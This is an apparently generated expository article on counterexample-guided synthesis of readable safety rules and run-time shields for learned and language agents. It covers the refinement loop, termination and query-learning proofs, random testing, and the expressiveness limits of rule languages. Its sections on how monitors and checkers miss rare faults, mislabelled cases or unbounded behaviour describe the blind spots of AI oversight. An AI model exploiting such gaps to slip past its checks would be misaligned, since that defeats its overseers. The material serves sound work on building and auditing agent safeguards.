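# Counterexample-guided synthesis of human-readable safety rules for learned agents

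## How the loop of proposing, testing and refining a rule works

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) automatically constructs a program or a logical rule. A search procedure proposes a candidate, and a checker looks for a case where the candidate fails. That case, the counterexample, constrains the next proposal. CEGIS comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that uses logic and proof to establish what programs do. Researchers have since applied it to safety rules for learned agents, which are systems that learned from data or reward how to choose actions. They aim for a rule that is correct and short enough for a person to audit.

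### Agents, traces and rules

A neural policy is a neural network that maps the observed state of an environment to an action. A policy that balances a pole on a moving cart takes in the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, and outputs a push to the left or right. A language agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as running code or querying a database. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as repeatedly observing the current state (including the conversation and earlier tool outputs), picking a tool and its arguments, and getting back an observation. An agent told to clean up temporary files may run a command that erases everything on the machine.

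The recorded sequence of events and actions in one run is a trace. In AutoSpec, a system that revises safety rules for language agents, each event in a trace carries a timestamp, an event type, a snapshot of the state, the action and the tool's output. A predicate is a named yes-or-no test on an event or state, such as "deletes a file" or "is near a stove", with a piece of code behind the name that computes the answer. A rule combines predicates, or measured variables such as the pole's angle, into a formula or short program that marks actions as forbidden or allowed. One rule from Ma and colleagues reads, lightly abbreviated,

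destructive(e) ∧ ¬temporary(e)

where e is an event, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". It blocks destructive commands unless they target temporary files. A whole trace counts as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events.

The case for writing such formulas is that a person can read a rule, dispute it, change one condition and leave the rest alone, or give it to a theorem prover. An engineer cannot find out whether an agent would ever delete a customer's only copy of a file by reading its network's weights, which are a long list of numbers. A team can train a second network as a classifier that gives each action a danger score. Ma and colleagues grant that classifiers adapt more easily than hand-written rules, but object that a score comes without a reason, which makes it hard to audit.

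Rules that are too cautious block harmless work, rules that are too lax let dangerous actions through, and both become outdated when developers update the model or add a tool. Automatic refinement is meant to help with these problems. But a rule is also only as clear as its predicates, and refinement does less to help with that. For example, someone who approves a rule with the condition "destructive and not temporary" is also trusting the code that decides what counts as temporary.

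### The four steps

The loop needs a rule language (the set of all rules the synthesizer may propose) and a specification (a formal statement of what counts as correct or safe behavior). It also keeps a list C of counterexamples, which starts empty.

1. The synthesizer picks a rule from the language that gives the right answer on every case in C.
2. The checker searches for a case on which this rule violates the specification.
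3. If the checker finds none, the loop ends and returns the rule. Otherwise the checker hands back a counterexample x.
4. The loop adds x to C and returns to step 1.

In round i, the synthesizer proposes the rule h with the highest score(h) among those that satisfy Cᵢ. The score can favor shorter rules, for example. If testing finds a counterexample x, the loop adds it to the set of cases, so Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {x}. If no rule in the language fits the cases, the loop stops without a rule, and the usual remedy is to enlarge the language.

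A concrete counterexample is much more informative than a bare "wrong" because it rules out every candidate that would fail on the same input, not just the one tried (Solar-Lezama, 2018, *Introduction to Program Synthesis*). *Theory*, a set of University of Washington course notes, shows how quickly this can narrow the search. Its example is a program that should return the sign of a number and has five blanks to fill. Each blank can hold −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible programs. The first candidate always returns 0, and the checker returns the input 5 as a counterexample. It returns −3 for the second candidate, and the third is correct.

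The same mechanism works poorly when wrong candidates fail only rarely. Solar-Lezama gives the example of finding a constant k such that x never equals y + k for any integers x and y. No such constant exists, but some constant works for any finite list of pairs, so the loop keeps proposing new constants and never ends. The loop has similar trouble with a safety rule that fails only in one unusual circumstance.

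### A small example: deleting files

In this example, rules use three predicates: the action *deletes* a file, the file is *temporary*, and the file is *backed up*. Each rule is a conjunction in which each predicate is required, negated or absent. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules, including the empty one, which blocks everything. A deletion is unsafe exactly when the file is neither temporary nor backed up, and every other action is safe. The checker has this specification, but the synthesizer receives only the cases that the checker passes on.

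The loop starts with one recorded accident, the deletion of a file that was neither temporary nor backed up. A rule blocks this event only if every condition in the rule is true of the event. The rule must therefore either require "deletes" or omit it, and either negate or omit each of the other two predicates, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. An expert's existing rule, "block every deletion", is one of these and serves as the first candidate.

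| Round | Candidate: block if the action | Counterexample | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deletes | safe deletion of a temporary file with no backup | 4 |
| 2 | deletes, file not temporary | safe deletion of a backed-up file that is not temporary | 2 |
| 3 | deletes, file not temporary, not backed up | none in all 8 possible cases | accepted |

Only rules that contain "not temporary" allow the first safe deletion, and only those that also contain "not backed up" allow the second. The two rules that remain differ in whether they mention deletion. The rule "not temporary and not backed up" agrees with all three recorded cases, but it would also stop the agent from reading a document that is neither temporary nor backed up. If the synthesizer had proposed this rule in round 3, the checker would have returned that case as a counterexample, and the loop would have needed one more round.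 Three predicates allow only 2³ = 8 combinations, so the checker can test them all.

The choice of counterexample also affects how many rules a round eliminates. If the file in round 1 had been both temporary and backed up, six rules would have survived instead of four, because either exception would explain why it was safe.

Real rule languages are far larger. AutoSpec has between 16 and 24 predicates for each domain, which gives between 43 million and 282 billion single conjunctions, and joining them with "or" gives even more rules. Even a large language may not contain the right rule. The example works because the right rule happens to be one of the 27.

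### Where the loop came from

Several lines of research contributed to this loop, and they differ mainly in what the loop refines. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner that identifies an unknown set by asking questions. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular item is in the set. In an equivalence query, it proposes a description of the whole set and receives either a yes or a counterexample, which is an item that belongs to the described set or the true set but not both. In a poker example, the unknown set contains all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second, and the learner proposes "the first hand has two or three cards of equal value". A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample, because it fits the description but the first hand loses. Counterexamples to a safety rule are either false alarms (safe cases that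 the rule blocks) or misses (unsafe cases that it allows).

Inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces logical rules, became a field of its own in 1991 with work by Stephen Muggleton. An ILP system takes background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, and outputs a set of rules H such that B and H together logically imply the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, give an example with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. Given their jobs and whether they like Lego, a system can induce that anyone who builds Lego for a living and likes Lego is happy. For safety rules, unsafe traces serve as the positive examples, safe traces as the negative ones, and the background knowledge records which predicates held at each event. ILP systems can often learn from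 few examples, and people can read the resulting formula.

In *Learning programs by learning from failures*, Cropper and Morel (2020) built Popper, an inductive logic programming (ILP) system that works in a loop of generating, testing and constraining. *Learning Higher-Order Programs without Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2021) describes this loop as based on counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). In Cropper and Morel's demonstration, Popper has eight candidate programs for finding the last letter of a word. It first tries "take the first letter", which fails for both "laura" and "penelope". This program is too specific, so Popper discards it along with two others that only add conditions to it. Popper then tries "take the second letter", which works for both names but also accepts m as the last letter of "emma". This program is too general, so Popper discards it along with two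 others that accept everything it accepts and more. The third program reverses the word and takes the first letter, which is correct. The same reasoning applies to safety rules. If a rule blocks a harmless action, every broader rule also blocks it, and if a rule misses a dangerous action, every narrower rule also misses it.

In hardware verification, the loop refined a model of the system. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presents a method for checking designs with too many states to examine. The method merges states into a coarser model and checks that model instead. A property that holds in the coarse model also holds in the real design, but a counterexample may be an artifact of the merging. In the paper's example, a traffic light's green and yellow states are merged into "go". The coarse model can stay in "go" forever, so it seems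 that the light might never return to red, although the real light always does. The method detects such spurious counterexamples, splits the merged state responsible and checks again. After three refinements, it found a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design that the group's earlier tools could not handle.

CEGIS proper began with program sketching. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, let a programmer write a partial program with holes and, separately, a slow but obviously correct version to serve as the specification. The synthesizer must find one way c of filling the holes such that the sketch S and the specification P agree on every input x:

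∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c)

The system handled the two quantifiers separately, using two solvers for Boolean formulas. One found a filling that worked on the inputs collected so far, and the other looked for an input on which that filling failed. For a program that counts the ones in a 16-bit word, the holes took 173 bits to fill and there were 65,536 possible inputs, but the loop finished after 21 rounds. Across the group's benchmarks, the number of rounds grew with the number of bits to fill in, not with the number of possible inputs. In 2008, *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, by Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, introduced the name CEGIS and the general form of the algorithm, and extended the method to programs with several parts running at once.

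*Sciduction* (2012) notes that because every round calls the checker again, the method suits problems in which checking a candidate is much easier than finding one. In the bit-counting task, the search for fillings took over 400 times as long as the checks. The four steps don't specify how to search for candidates, and some recent systems use a language model to propose them.

### What the finished rule is for

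A rule that comes out of the loop can replace the agent, shield it or describe it, and the guarantee differs in each case.

When a rule or short program replaces a neural policy, the network is no longer part of the running system, though it may have served as a teacher for the program. Whatever the checker established about the program therefore holds for the running agent. But the program must do the whole job, so performance drops if the rule language isn't expressive enough to match the network. This kind of replacement is plausible for a controller with a handful of inputs, but no short formula is going to replace a language model that writes software.

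A shield leaves the agent in place and checks each proposed action at run time, blocking or replacing any that break a rule. The rules only have to specify what to forbid, not how to do the task, which is why work on language agents tends to use shields. Ma and colleagues present AutoSpec's rules as one layer of defense alongside safety training, neural guardrails and sandboxes that isolate the agent's code. A shield protects only against actions that pass through it, and it needs a safe alternative to the actions it blocks. Doing nothing is usually harmless when the blocked action is deleting a file, but not when it is steering a moving car.

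A rule used as a description tells a reader what the network does, without choosing or blocking actions. It is judged by its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the network's decisions. A counterexample here is a state in which the rule and the network disagree, whether or not the network's choice is safe. A perfectly faithful description of a dangerous policy is therefore a dangerous rule, though a reader may notice the danger. At 95% fidelity, the description is wrong about one decision in twenty, and those may include the dangerous ones.

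### Who or what does the checking

The loop's result is only as reliable as its checker. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) treat Angluin's query learning and CEGIS as two cases of one scheme, in which a learner queries an oracle. The oracle is often a general-purpose solver and sometimes a human user. In CEGIS, the oracle doesn't have to be able to prove a candidate correct, as long as the counterexamples it reports are genuine.

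A prover covers all cases within its model, including those nobody has observed. A sound prover is right whenever it declares a program correct, but it may reject good programs. A bounded prover searches only to a fixed depth and can pass a program that fails beyond it. Even a sound prover only checks a program against its specification, which is easy to get wrong. Solar-Lezama shows this with sorting. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program may return five fives for the list 3, 2, 4, 2, 1. Requiring that every output item occur in the input still permits five threes. Also requiring that every input item occur in the output still permits 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, which is missing a two and has an extra four.

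Language agents seldom have a specification against which a rule can be proved correct, so verifying a rule usually means checking it against a collection of traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. After the three labelled cases in the file example, two rules fit perfectly, and one of them forbids reading documents. Labelled traces cannot distinguish the two rules until someone records a harmless read. Labels can also be mistaken. Jha and Seshia note that formal synthesis normally assumes correct labels and requires a rule that fits every one, while ordinary machine learning tolerates noise and some error. AutoSpec uses the loop from formal synthesis but judges success as machine learning does, accepting a revised rule if its score on the traces improves, even when some counterexamples remain unresolved.

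A person can also check the rule directly, and someone reading "not temporary and not backed up" might well notice that it doesn't mention deletion. But people judge single cases more reliably than whole rules. Angluin thought it reasonable to ask an expert to classify examples, but perhaps unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries, which ask whether a whole rule is right. She suggested testing the rule on randomly drawn, classified examples instead. This gives a weaker result, because the rule is only probably close to right on cases from the same source. In AutoSpec's intended setting, much of the labelling would also come from people judging single cases, as users approve or reject an agent's proposed tool calls.

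### Precision, recall and F1

Checking a rule against labelled traces gives it a score instead of a proof. Precision is the share of blocked traces that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe traces that the rule blocks. Suppose 20 of 100 traces are unsafe, and a rule blocks 24 traces, 18 of them unsafe. The rule raises 6 false alarms and misses 2 unsafe traces, so its precision is 18/24 = 0.75 and its recall is 18/20 = 0.90.

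F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.82 here. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A rule that blocks all 100 traces has perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, so its F1 is only 0.33.

Two rules with the same F1 score can differ in how many unsafe traces they miss, which matters most for safety. A rule that raises no false alarms but misses 6 of the 20 unsafe traces scores 0.82, the same as the original rule, which missed 2. Precision also depends on how common unsafe traces are in the test set. If one trace in a thousand were unsafe and the original rule's error rates stayed the same, then out of 100,000 traces it would catch 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and raise about 7,500 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 0.75 to about 0.01.

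## Proofs about when the loop ends and what its answer guarantees

In the file-deletion example, the loop accepted a rule after two counterexamples. Any loop eventually stops if its rule language is finite and its checker is exact, meaning that the checker finds a counterexample whenever one exists and never reports a false one.

For the proof, suppose the language contains N rules, one of which is correct. Each time the checker refutes a rule h with a counterexample x, the loop adds x to the list C with the right answer. Because h now disagrees with C, the synthesizer can never propose it again, so each rejection removes at least one candidate. The correct rule agrees with every case, so it is never removed. After at most N − 1 rejections, it is the only rule left. For the 27 rules in the file example, the limit is 26 rejections. If the language contains no correct rule, the loop stops without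 one after at most N rejections.

The proof assumes that the synthesizer never repeats a rule that a counterexample has refuted. A logical solver meets this condition because it treats C as a hard constraint, but a language model that only reads the counterexamples in its prompt may repeat a refuted rule. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write access-control policies and a prover to check them. It detects when the model returns to an earlier candidate, tells the model so, and by default stops after 20 attempts. *ConVer* (2026), a software verification system, allows ten rounds of refinement and then reports the result as inconclusive.

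*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) gives a termination proof for such systems. It models the work as four stages, each of which the language model passes with probability δ per attempt, so the process finishes after 4/δ attempts on average. With δ = 0.2, that is 20 attempts. But the theorem assumes δ is fixed and greater than zero. If the language model can't find the right rule, δ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

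### Infinite rule languages

Solar-Lezama's search for a constant never ended because no constant was correct. With infinitely many candidates, the loop can also run forever when the language contains a correct rule. Suppose every payment is safe, and the candidate rules for a payment agent are "block nothing" and "block payments above k dollars" for every whole number k. The synthesizer proposes a limit of 100 dollars, and the checker returns a safe payment of 101 dollars. This refutes every limit up to 100 but leaves infinitely many higher ones. A synthesizer that always prefers a numerical limit will keep raising it and never try the correct rule, "block nothing".

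Trying the rules in a better order would solve this particular problem. Angluin points out that a learner can number the rules and propose them in order until the checker accepts one. This always reaches the correct rule if it is on the list, but nobody knows in advance how far down it is. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some infinite languages, no single limit on the expected number of rounds holds for every target, even if the checker picks its counterexamples at random.

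Rules for controllers often contain real-valued thresholds, whose possible values cannot all be put in a numbered list. Suppose a pole becomes unsafe at an angle of 0.2 radians and the synthesizer proposes a threshold of 0.3. The checker might return an unsafe angle of 0.25. The synthesizer then tries 0.24, the checker returns 0.22, and the two can keep approaching 0.2 forever without reaching it. Rounding thresholds to the nearest hundredth, within a fixed range, makes the language finite and guarantees that the loop ends, but it excludes any correct threshold that falls between two hundredths.

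### How many rounds a finite language needs

A guarantee of at most N − 1 rejections is of little use if N is in the billions, and in the worst case the loop needs that many. In Angluin's example, each rule picks out exactly one of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, which here represents the one command to block. Whenever the learner proposes blocking the wrong command, the checker can return that command as a false alarm, which eliminates only the proposed rule. For 20-bit strings, the learner may need 1,048,575 proposals.

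The remedy is for the learner to propose a majority vote, which blocks exactly those cases that more than half of the surviving rules would block. Any counterexample then shows that the vote was wrong on some case and eliminates at least half of the surviving rules, so the learner needs at most log₂ N counterexamples. For single conjunctions, this limit is only 25 in AutoSpec's smallest language and 38 in its largest.

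However, the vote may not be a rule in the language. In the file example, fewer than half of the rules (8 of 27) block any given event, so the first vote is to block nothing, which none of the 27 rules does. The recorded accident refutes this vote and leaves eight rules. Deletions of files that are neither temporary nor backed up are the only events that more than half of these eight block, so the second vote is the correct rule.

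This favorable result is typical of conjunctions. Angluin shows that the majority vote of all conjunctions that fit the evidence is itself a conjunction, containing every condition that no counterexample has ruled out. That conjunction can still be too long to read easily. If each condition may be an "or" of up to two predicates or their negations, 24 predicates allow up to 49² = 2,401 conditions, and the learner's first proposal contains all of them.

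Rules that join several conjunctions with "or", as AutoSpec's do, are harder to learn. Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no algorithm can learn all such rules exactly in polynomial time from proposals and counterexamples alone, if every proposal must have that same form. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) The proof uses a checker that answers each proposal with a case on which almost all the remaining candidates disagree with the proposal, so the counterexample eliminates only the small fraction that agree. Proposing the majority vote of the remaining candidates would get around this checker and keep the number of rounds small, but in these examples the vote has no representation of polynomial size.

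A vote can also give a meaningless result, as in Braverman and colleagues' example of learning a ranking. Suppose three rankings survive: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of them place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A, so the vote produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

Real checkers usually return more useful counterexamples than this. If the checker draws its counterexample at random from the cases where the proposal is wrong, the learner can propose only rules from the language and still finish quickly. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) credits Angluin and Dohrn with a method that needs log₂ N rounds on average. In the language of single commands, a wrong proposal differs from the correct rule on only two commands, the one it wrongly blocks and the one it should have blocked, so a random counterexample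 reveals the correct rule half the time. Braverman and colleagues extend the logarithmic bound to checkers that always return the first counterexample in some fixed order, such as simplest first. However, their learner has to know how the checker chooses, and it must consider all the surviving rules before each proposal, which is impractical for a language with billions of rules.

### Asking about single cases

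So far the learner has used only equivalence queries, in which it asks the checker whether a whole rule is correct. Membership queries, in which it asks whether one particular case is unsafe, can greatly help it learn rules about the order of events. For example, a rule might forbid opening a network connection at any point after reading a password file. A finite automaton, which reads events one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, can express such a rule.

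Angluin proved in 1990 that equivalence queries alone don't allow finite automata to be learned in polynomial time. Membership queries alone don't either, because the learner may have to guess a single forbidden sequence, as if it were a password. An algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 uses both kinds of query to learn any finite automaton in polynomial time. This is a reason to let a synthesizer ask a user about individual actions as well as receive counterexamples to its rules.

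### Which counterexamples the checker returns

Jha and Seshia study how the choice of counterexamples affects what the loop can learn from an infinite language. They represent each candidate as a set of whole numbers. For a safety rule, each number could stand for a possible run, with longer runs numbered higher, and the set would contain the runs the rule allows. The synthesizer receives a stream of safe runs, and a counterexample is an unsafe run that its current rule allows. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct set, even if it never confirms that the set is correct.

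| Counterexamples returned | Example of such a checker | What the loop can learn, compared with arbitrary counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest | A prover that finds the shortest failing run | The same |
| Only those below a fixed size | A bounded prover | Strictly less |
| Only those smaller than some safe run already seen | Simulation for no longer than the longest known safe run | Less with unlimited memory; with limited memory, some languages become learnable and others stop being so |

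Receiving the smallest counterexamples does not expand what the loop can learn, because the synthesizer can find them itself. If it receives run 40 as a counterexample, it can query the smaller runs one by one. Receiving the smallest counterexample may still reduce the number of rounds, since choosing the smallest follows one of the fixed orders that Braverman and colleagues cover.

A fixed limit on the size of counterexamples can prevent the synthesizer from finding the correct set. A checker that reports only numbers below 100 gives identical answers whether the correct set is "all numbers above 150" or "all numbers above 200". Jha and Seshia's proof uses sets of this kind, but it has a gap because the synthesizer also receives the safe runs, and the smallest of those would eventually reveal the correct set. The conclusion still holds for other sets, where the safe runs don't settle which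 set is correct.

The third kind of checker can miss errors in a similar way. If the correct set is "all numbers up to i", every unsafe run is longer than every safe one, so the checker never returns a counterexample. Its advantage with limited memory arises because its answers depend on the safe runs seen so far, so a synthesizer that no longer stores those runs can partly reconstruct them through further queries.

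For finite languages, Jha and Seshia relate the number of examples to the teaching dimension, which is the number of labelled cases a perfectly helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest rule in the language. In some languages it is as high as N − 1. Singling out the correct rule in the file example takes four cases: the accident and one safe case for each of the three conditions. The loop stopped after three because its candidate happened to be right, and the exact checker could confirm this even though another rule still fitted the recorded cases.

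### Random tests in place of an exact checker

When no exact checker is available, the loop can fall back on the random tests that Angluin suggested. A case that the proposal gets wrong serves as the counterexample, and the loop accepts a proposal that passes every test. Angluin worked out how many tests this takes, and *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives the formula. For the i-th proposal the number of tests, rounded up, is

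qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

where ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate and δ is the accepted risk of ending up with a worse rule.

A rule that errs on more than a share ε of cases passes q independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). With q = qᵢ, this last bound equals δ/2ⁱ. The bounds for all rounds add up to δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ. The number of tests has to grow each round because every new proposal is another chance for a bad rule to pass.

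For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993. These numbers are manageable, but passing the tests guarantees only that, with 95% confidence, the accepted rule is wrong on at most 1% of cases from the same source. The rule could still be wrong 10,000 times in a million tool calls, and the formula gives a harmless false alarm the same weight as the loss of a database.

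The main weakness of random testing is that it can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one run out of 10,000, the chance that it appears in none of 1,000 random runs is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 30,000 runs.

### A wall that random tests miss

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, tested this arithmetic on code world models, which are programs that a language model writes to predict how an environment responds to actions. A planner searches these predictions for the best action. A program is accepted if it reproduces a sample of recorded runs, which is the same kind of test that safety rules go through.

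In one environment, a cart moves along a track with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, behind a wall. A cart that moves at random touches the wall in about 1% of runs. At the measured rate, a program that omits the wall should have a 66.2% chance of passing a test of 40 random runs. It passed 66.7% of 300 such tests.

Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini write the program from 40 random runs and a description that left out the wall. Of 40 independent samples, 20 contained no contact with the wall. In all 20 cases, the resulting program passed the test but left out the wall. The planner relied on that program, drove toward the large reward, and got stuck against the wall in every episode.

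So an event that occurred in 1% of the test runs occurred in all of the planner's runs. Angluin's bound covers only cases from the same source as the tests, and an agent that pursues a reward is a different source from one that moves at random. A planner is especially likely to find the error because the error makes the large reward look reachable.

Stricter matching didn't help. When Aguilar Martín lowered the permitted numerical error from 0.3 to a billionth, the wall-free program passed just as often, because its predictions are exact everywhere except at the wall. A second, independent test of 40 runs helps, but both samples still miss the wall with probability 0.44. A more capable language model could at best guess that there is a wall, because the sample contains no evidence of one.

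Even a sample that contains the fault doesn't ensure a correct rule. When the runs included contact with a simple barrier, such as the wall or a stop on a swinging pendulum, the GPT-5.4 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. With a two-dimensional obstacle, such as a disc that stops anything entering it, none of 156 attempts recovered the region. The models usually wrote a threshold on a single coordinate instead. In the treatment with the widest coverage, a three-line least-squares fit recovered the disc from every sample, so the models failed there even though the samples contained enough information to identify it.

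### Specifications, environment models and labels

An exact checker removes the uncertainty of sampling, but a flawed specification can still let a wrong rule through, as in the sorting example. Vatsa and colleagues' results on access-control policies suggest how often this happens. Given 200 written requirements with known correct policies, their system returned 197 policies that passed every check against its own formal plan, but 19 of these differed from the correct policy.

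A proof about a physical system also depends on a model of the environment. Given the cart model that omits the wall, a prover could correctly prove that the cart reaches the right-hand side, even though the real cart would hit the wall.

When people label the cases, the elimination argument depends on every label being right. Suppose that in the file example someone wrongly labels the deletion of a temporary file with no backup as unsafe. The correct rule allows that deletion, so the loop permanently discards it. The rule "deletes, and not backed up" now fits all eight labelled cases, and the loop accepts it without detecting the mistake. The agent can then delete temporary files only if they are backed up. Halving makes such a mistake more damaging, because one false counterexample removes at least half of the surviving rules, including the correct one.

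One defense is to discard a rule only after several contradictions. If at most k counterexamples are false, a loop that discards a rule at its (k + 1)-th contradiction never discards the correct one. It may need up to N(k + 1) − 1 rejections instead of N − 1. Some increase is unavoidable. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026) proves that learning a ranking of n items with up to k false counterexamples takes at least on the order of n log n + nk proposals, so each additional false counterexample can add about n proposals.

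Tolerating contradictions in this way helps when the checker makes occasional mistakes and then goes back to giving true answers, but it doesn't fix a permanent wrong label in a dataset. In the file example with k = 1, the correct rule would survive its single contradiction, but "deletes, and not backed up" would have none and would look better.

Noise can also bring back the problem of loops that never end. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) studies automaton learning when some answers are wrong. The noisy answers may describe a set that no finite automaton can capture, so the learner could keep adding states forever. The paper's version of the algorithm therefore stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns its current automaton.

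## Proofs about what rules can express and what a monitor can enforce

The termination proofs assume that the rule language contains a correct rule. Whether it does depends on what its predicates record and how the language can combine them. Enforcing a correct rule requires a monitor, the part of a shield that watches a run and decides when to intervene. Other proofs cover which rules a monitor can enforce.

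### Four kinds of rule language

The table lists four kinds of rule language in order of expressiveness. Each can express every rule that the ones above it can.

| Rule language | A rule it adds | A rule it can't express | Can an algorithm always decide whether two rules are equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean tests on one event | Never delete a file unless it is temporary | Pay an invoice only after someone approves it | Yes |
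| LTLf | Pay an invoice only after someone approves it | Write only after an even number of toggles | Yes |
| Finite automata | Write only after an even number of toggles | End with as many returns as loans | Yes |
| General programs | End with as many returns as loans | Run a script only if it would never delete a file | No |

The example rule from AutoSpec, "destructive and not temporary", is a Boolean test on one event. A payment event can look the same whether or not anyone approved the invoice beforehand, and a test on that event alone then gives the same result. A developer can add the predicate "someone has approved this invoice", but the code behind it must search earlier events, so part of the rule is in code that a reader of the formula doesn't see.

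LTLf, or linear temporal logic on finite traces, is a language for rules about the order of events in a run that ends. It adds two operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Next" refers to the following event. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ holds now or at some later event, and that φ holds at every event before that. Two useful abbreviations follow from these. F φ means that φ holds now or later, and G φ means that φ holds from now to the end of the run. The payment rule becomes

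(¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay

so either no payment comes before an approval, or no payment happens at all.

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), explain that LTLf has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over finite sequences. This logic can state that a property holds at every position in a trace or at some position, and that one position comes before another. It can express many practical rules, but not the rule that a trace must have an even number of events.

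### Why LTLf can't count toggles

Suppose an agent must not write to a database while backups are off. Backups are on at the start, a single command toggles them, and the trace records only toggles and writes. Writing is then safe only after an even number of toggles.

No LTLf formula expresses this rule. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved a similar result for infinite sequences, and the same argument works here. Consider traces that consist of i toggles followed by one write. A formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces with i > n. The proof goes through the ways of building a formula:

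- A predicate tests the first event, which is a toggle in all these traces.
- "And", "or" and "not" combine values that are already the same for all of them.
- "Next" skips one toggle and uses up one of the n operators, so the remaining formula still has fewer "next" operators than there are toggles left.
- "Until" checks one position after another. Its two parts keep the same values as long as more than n toggles remain, so extra toggles don't change the result.

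A formula with three "next" operators therefore gives the same answer after four toggles as after five, although writing is safe only after four.

The difficulty disappears if the system has separate "on" and "off" commands, because LTLf can forbid writing between an "off" and the next "on". *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) describes an extension with modular predicates, which can test whether a position is even. These predicates can express a rule such as "run a check at every second step", but they can't count toggles when other events can occur between them.

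A finite automaton can express the toggle rule with only two states, "backups on" and "backups off". Regular expressions have the same power as automata, but De Giacomo and Vardi suspect that people avoid both as specification languages because they seem procedural and low-level. They propose LDLf, a logic that adds regular expressions to LTLf and can express everything a finite automaton can.

A finite automaton cannot check a rule that requires unlimited counting. Suppose a library agent may end its run only after as many returns as loans, and an automaton with k states checks this. The number of loans can take k + 1 values from 0 to k, so two different counts, a and b, must lead to the same state. If exactly a returns follow, the automaton gives the same verdict in both cases, but returns equal loans in only one, so the verdict is wrong in the other.

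This limit matters less in practice than it may seem. If at most ten books are out at any time, the automaton has to distinguish only eleven counts. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), thought the security policies of real systems need only modest memory. Rules about rates are harder to express. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, gives the example of a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window. Ordinary temporal logic has no arithmetic, so such a rule needs a finite encoding or a richer language.

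### What expressiveness costs

Someone who edits a rule will want to know whether the new version allows anything that the old one blocked. For Boolean rules, a tool can compare the two on every combination of predicate values. For LTLf and finite automata, an algorithm can always decide whether one rule implies another and, if it doesn't, find a trace that shows the difference. De Giacomo and Vardi state that deciding implication is PSPACE-complete for LTLf. The memory required grows polynomially with the size of the formulas, but known algorithms can take exponential time. LDLf, which can express everything that finite automata can, has the same worst-case complexity.

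Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, establishes that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The deletion rule in the table shows why. For any program P that only performs a calculation, we can write a script that runs P and then deletes a file. The script deletes the file if and only if P finishes. An algorithm that could always predict the deletion could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

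A checker can still prove many scripts harmless. But if an agent may run only the scripts it has proved harmless, the checker will reject some harmless ones. A monitor doesn't need to predict what a script will do, because it lets the script start and blocks the deletion if the script attempts it.

### Rules over data

Many safety rules compare quantities, such as a position and the edge of a cliff. LTLf has only yes-or-no predicates, so someone must either write the comparisons by hand or encode each number as bits. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) instead uses TSLf, a form of temporal stream logic for finite traces. TSLf formulas can compare variables and describe how they change, and the paper's system learns them from successful and failed runs.

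In the game FrozenLake, a player must cross a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. The system inferred from two successful and two failed runs that the player must never move up. This rule fitted all four runs but had nothing to do with the holes, and a controller built from it walked down into one. With that failure added to the examples, the system inferred a second rule that prohibited two of the three holes, and the controller fell into the remaining one. The third rule prohibited all three holes, and the controller then won consistently.

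Because the rule compares the player's position with the positions of the holes, it also works on boards with a different layout. With 12 successful and 12 failed training runs, the system won all 50 test games. Three methods that imitate successful players each won at most 42, even with 1,000 training runs.

When Kouteili and colleagues encoded the same numbers as bits, LTLf mining produced formulas such as "eventually, bit 1 of x is true", from which a reader learns nothing about holes. The richer language, TSLf, didn't guarantee a natural formula either. One mined TSLf rule requires the player to be in one hole exactly when the player is in another. The rule is correct, but a reader has to work out that the holes are on different squares, so the player can satisfy it only by avoiding both.

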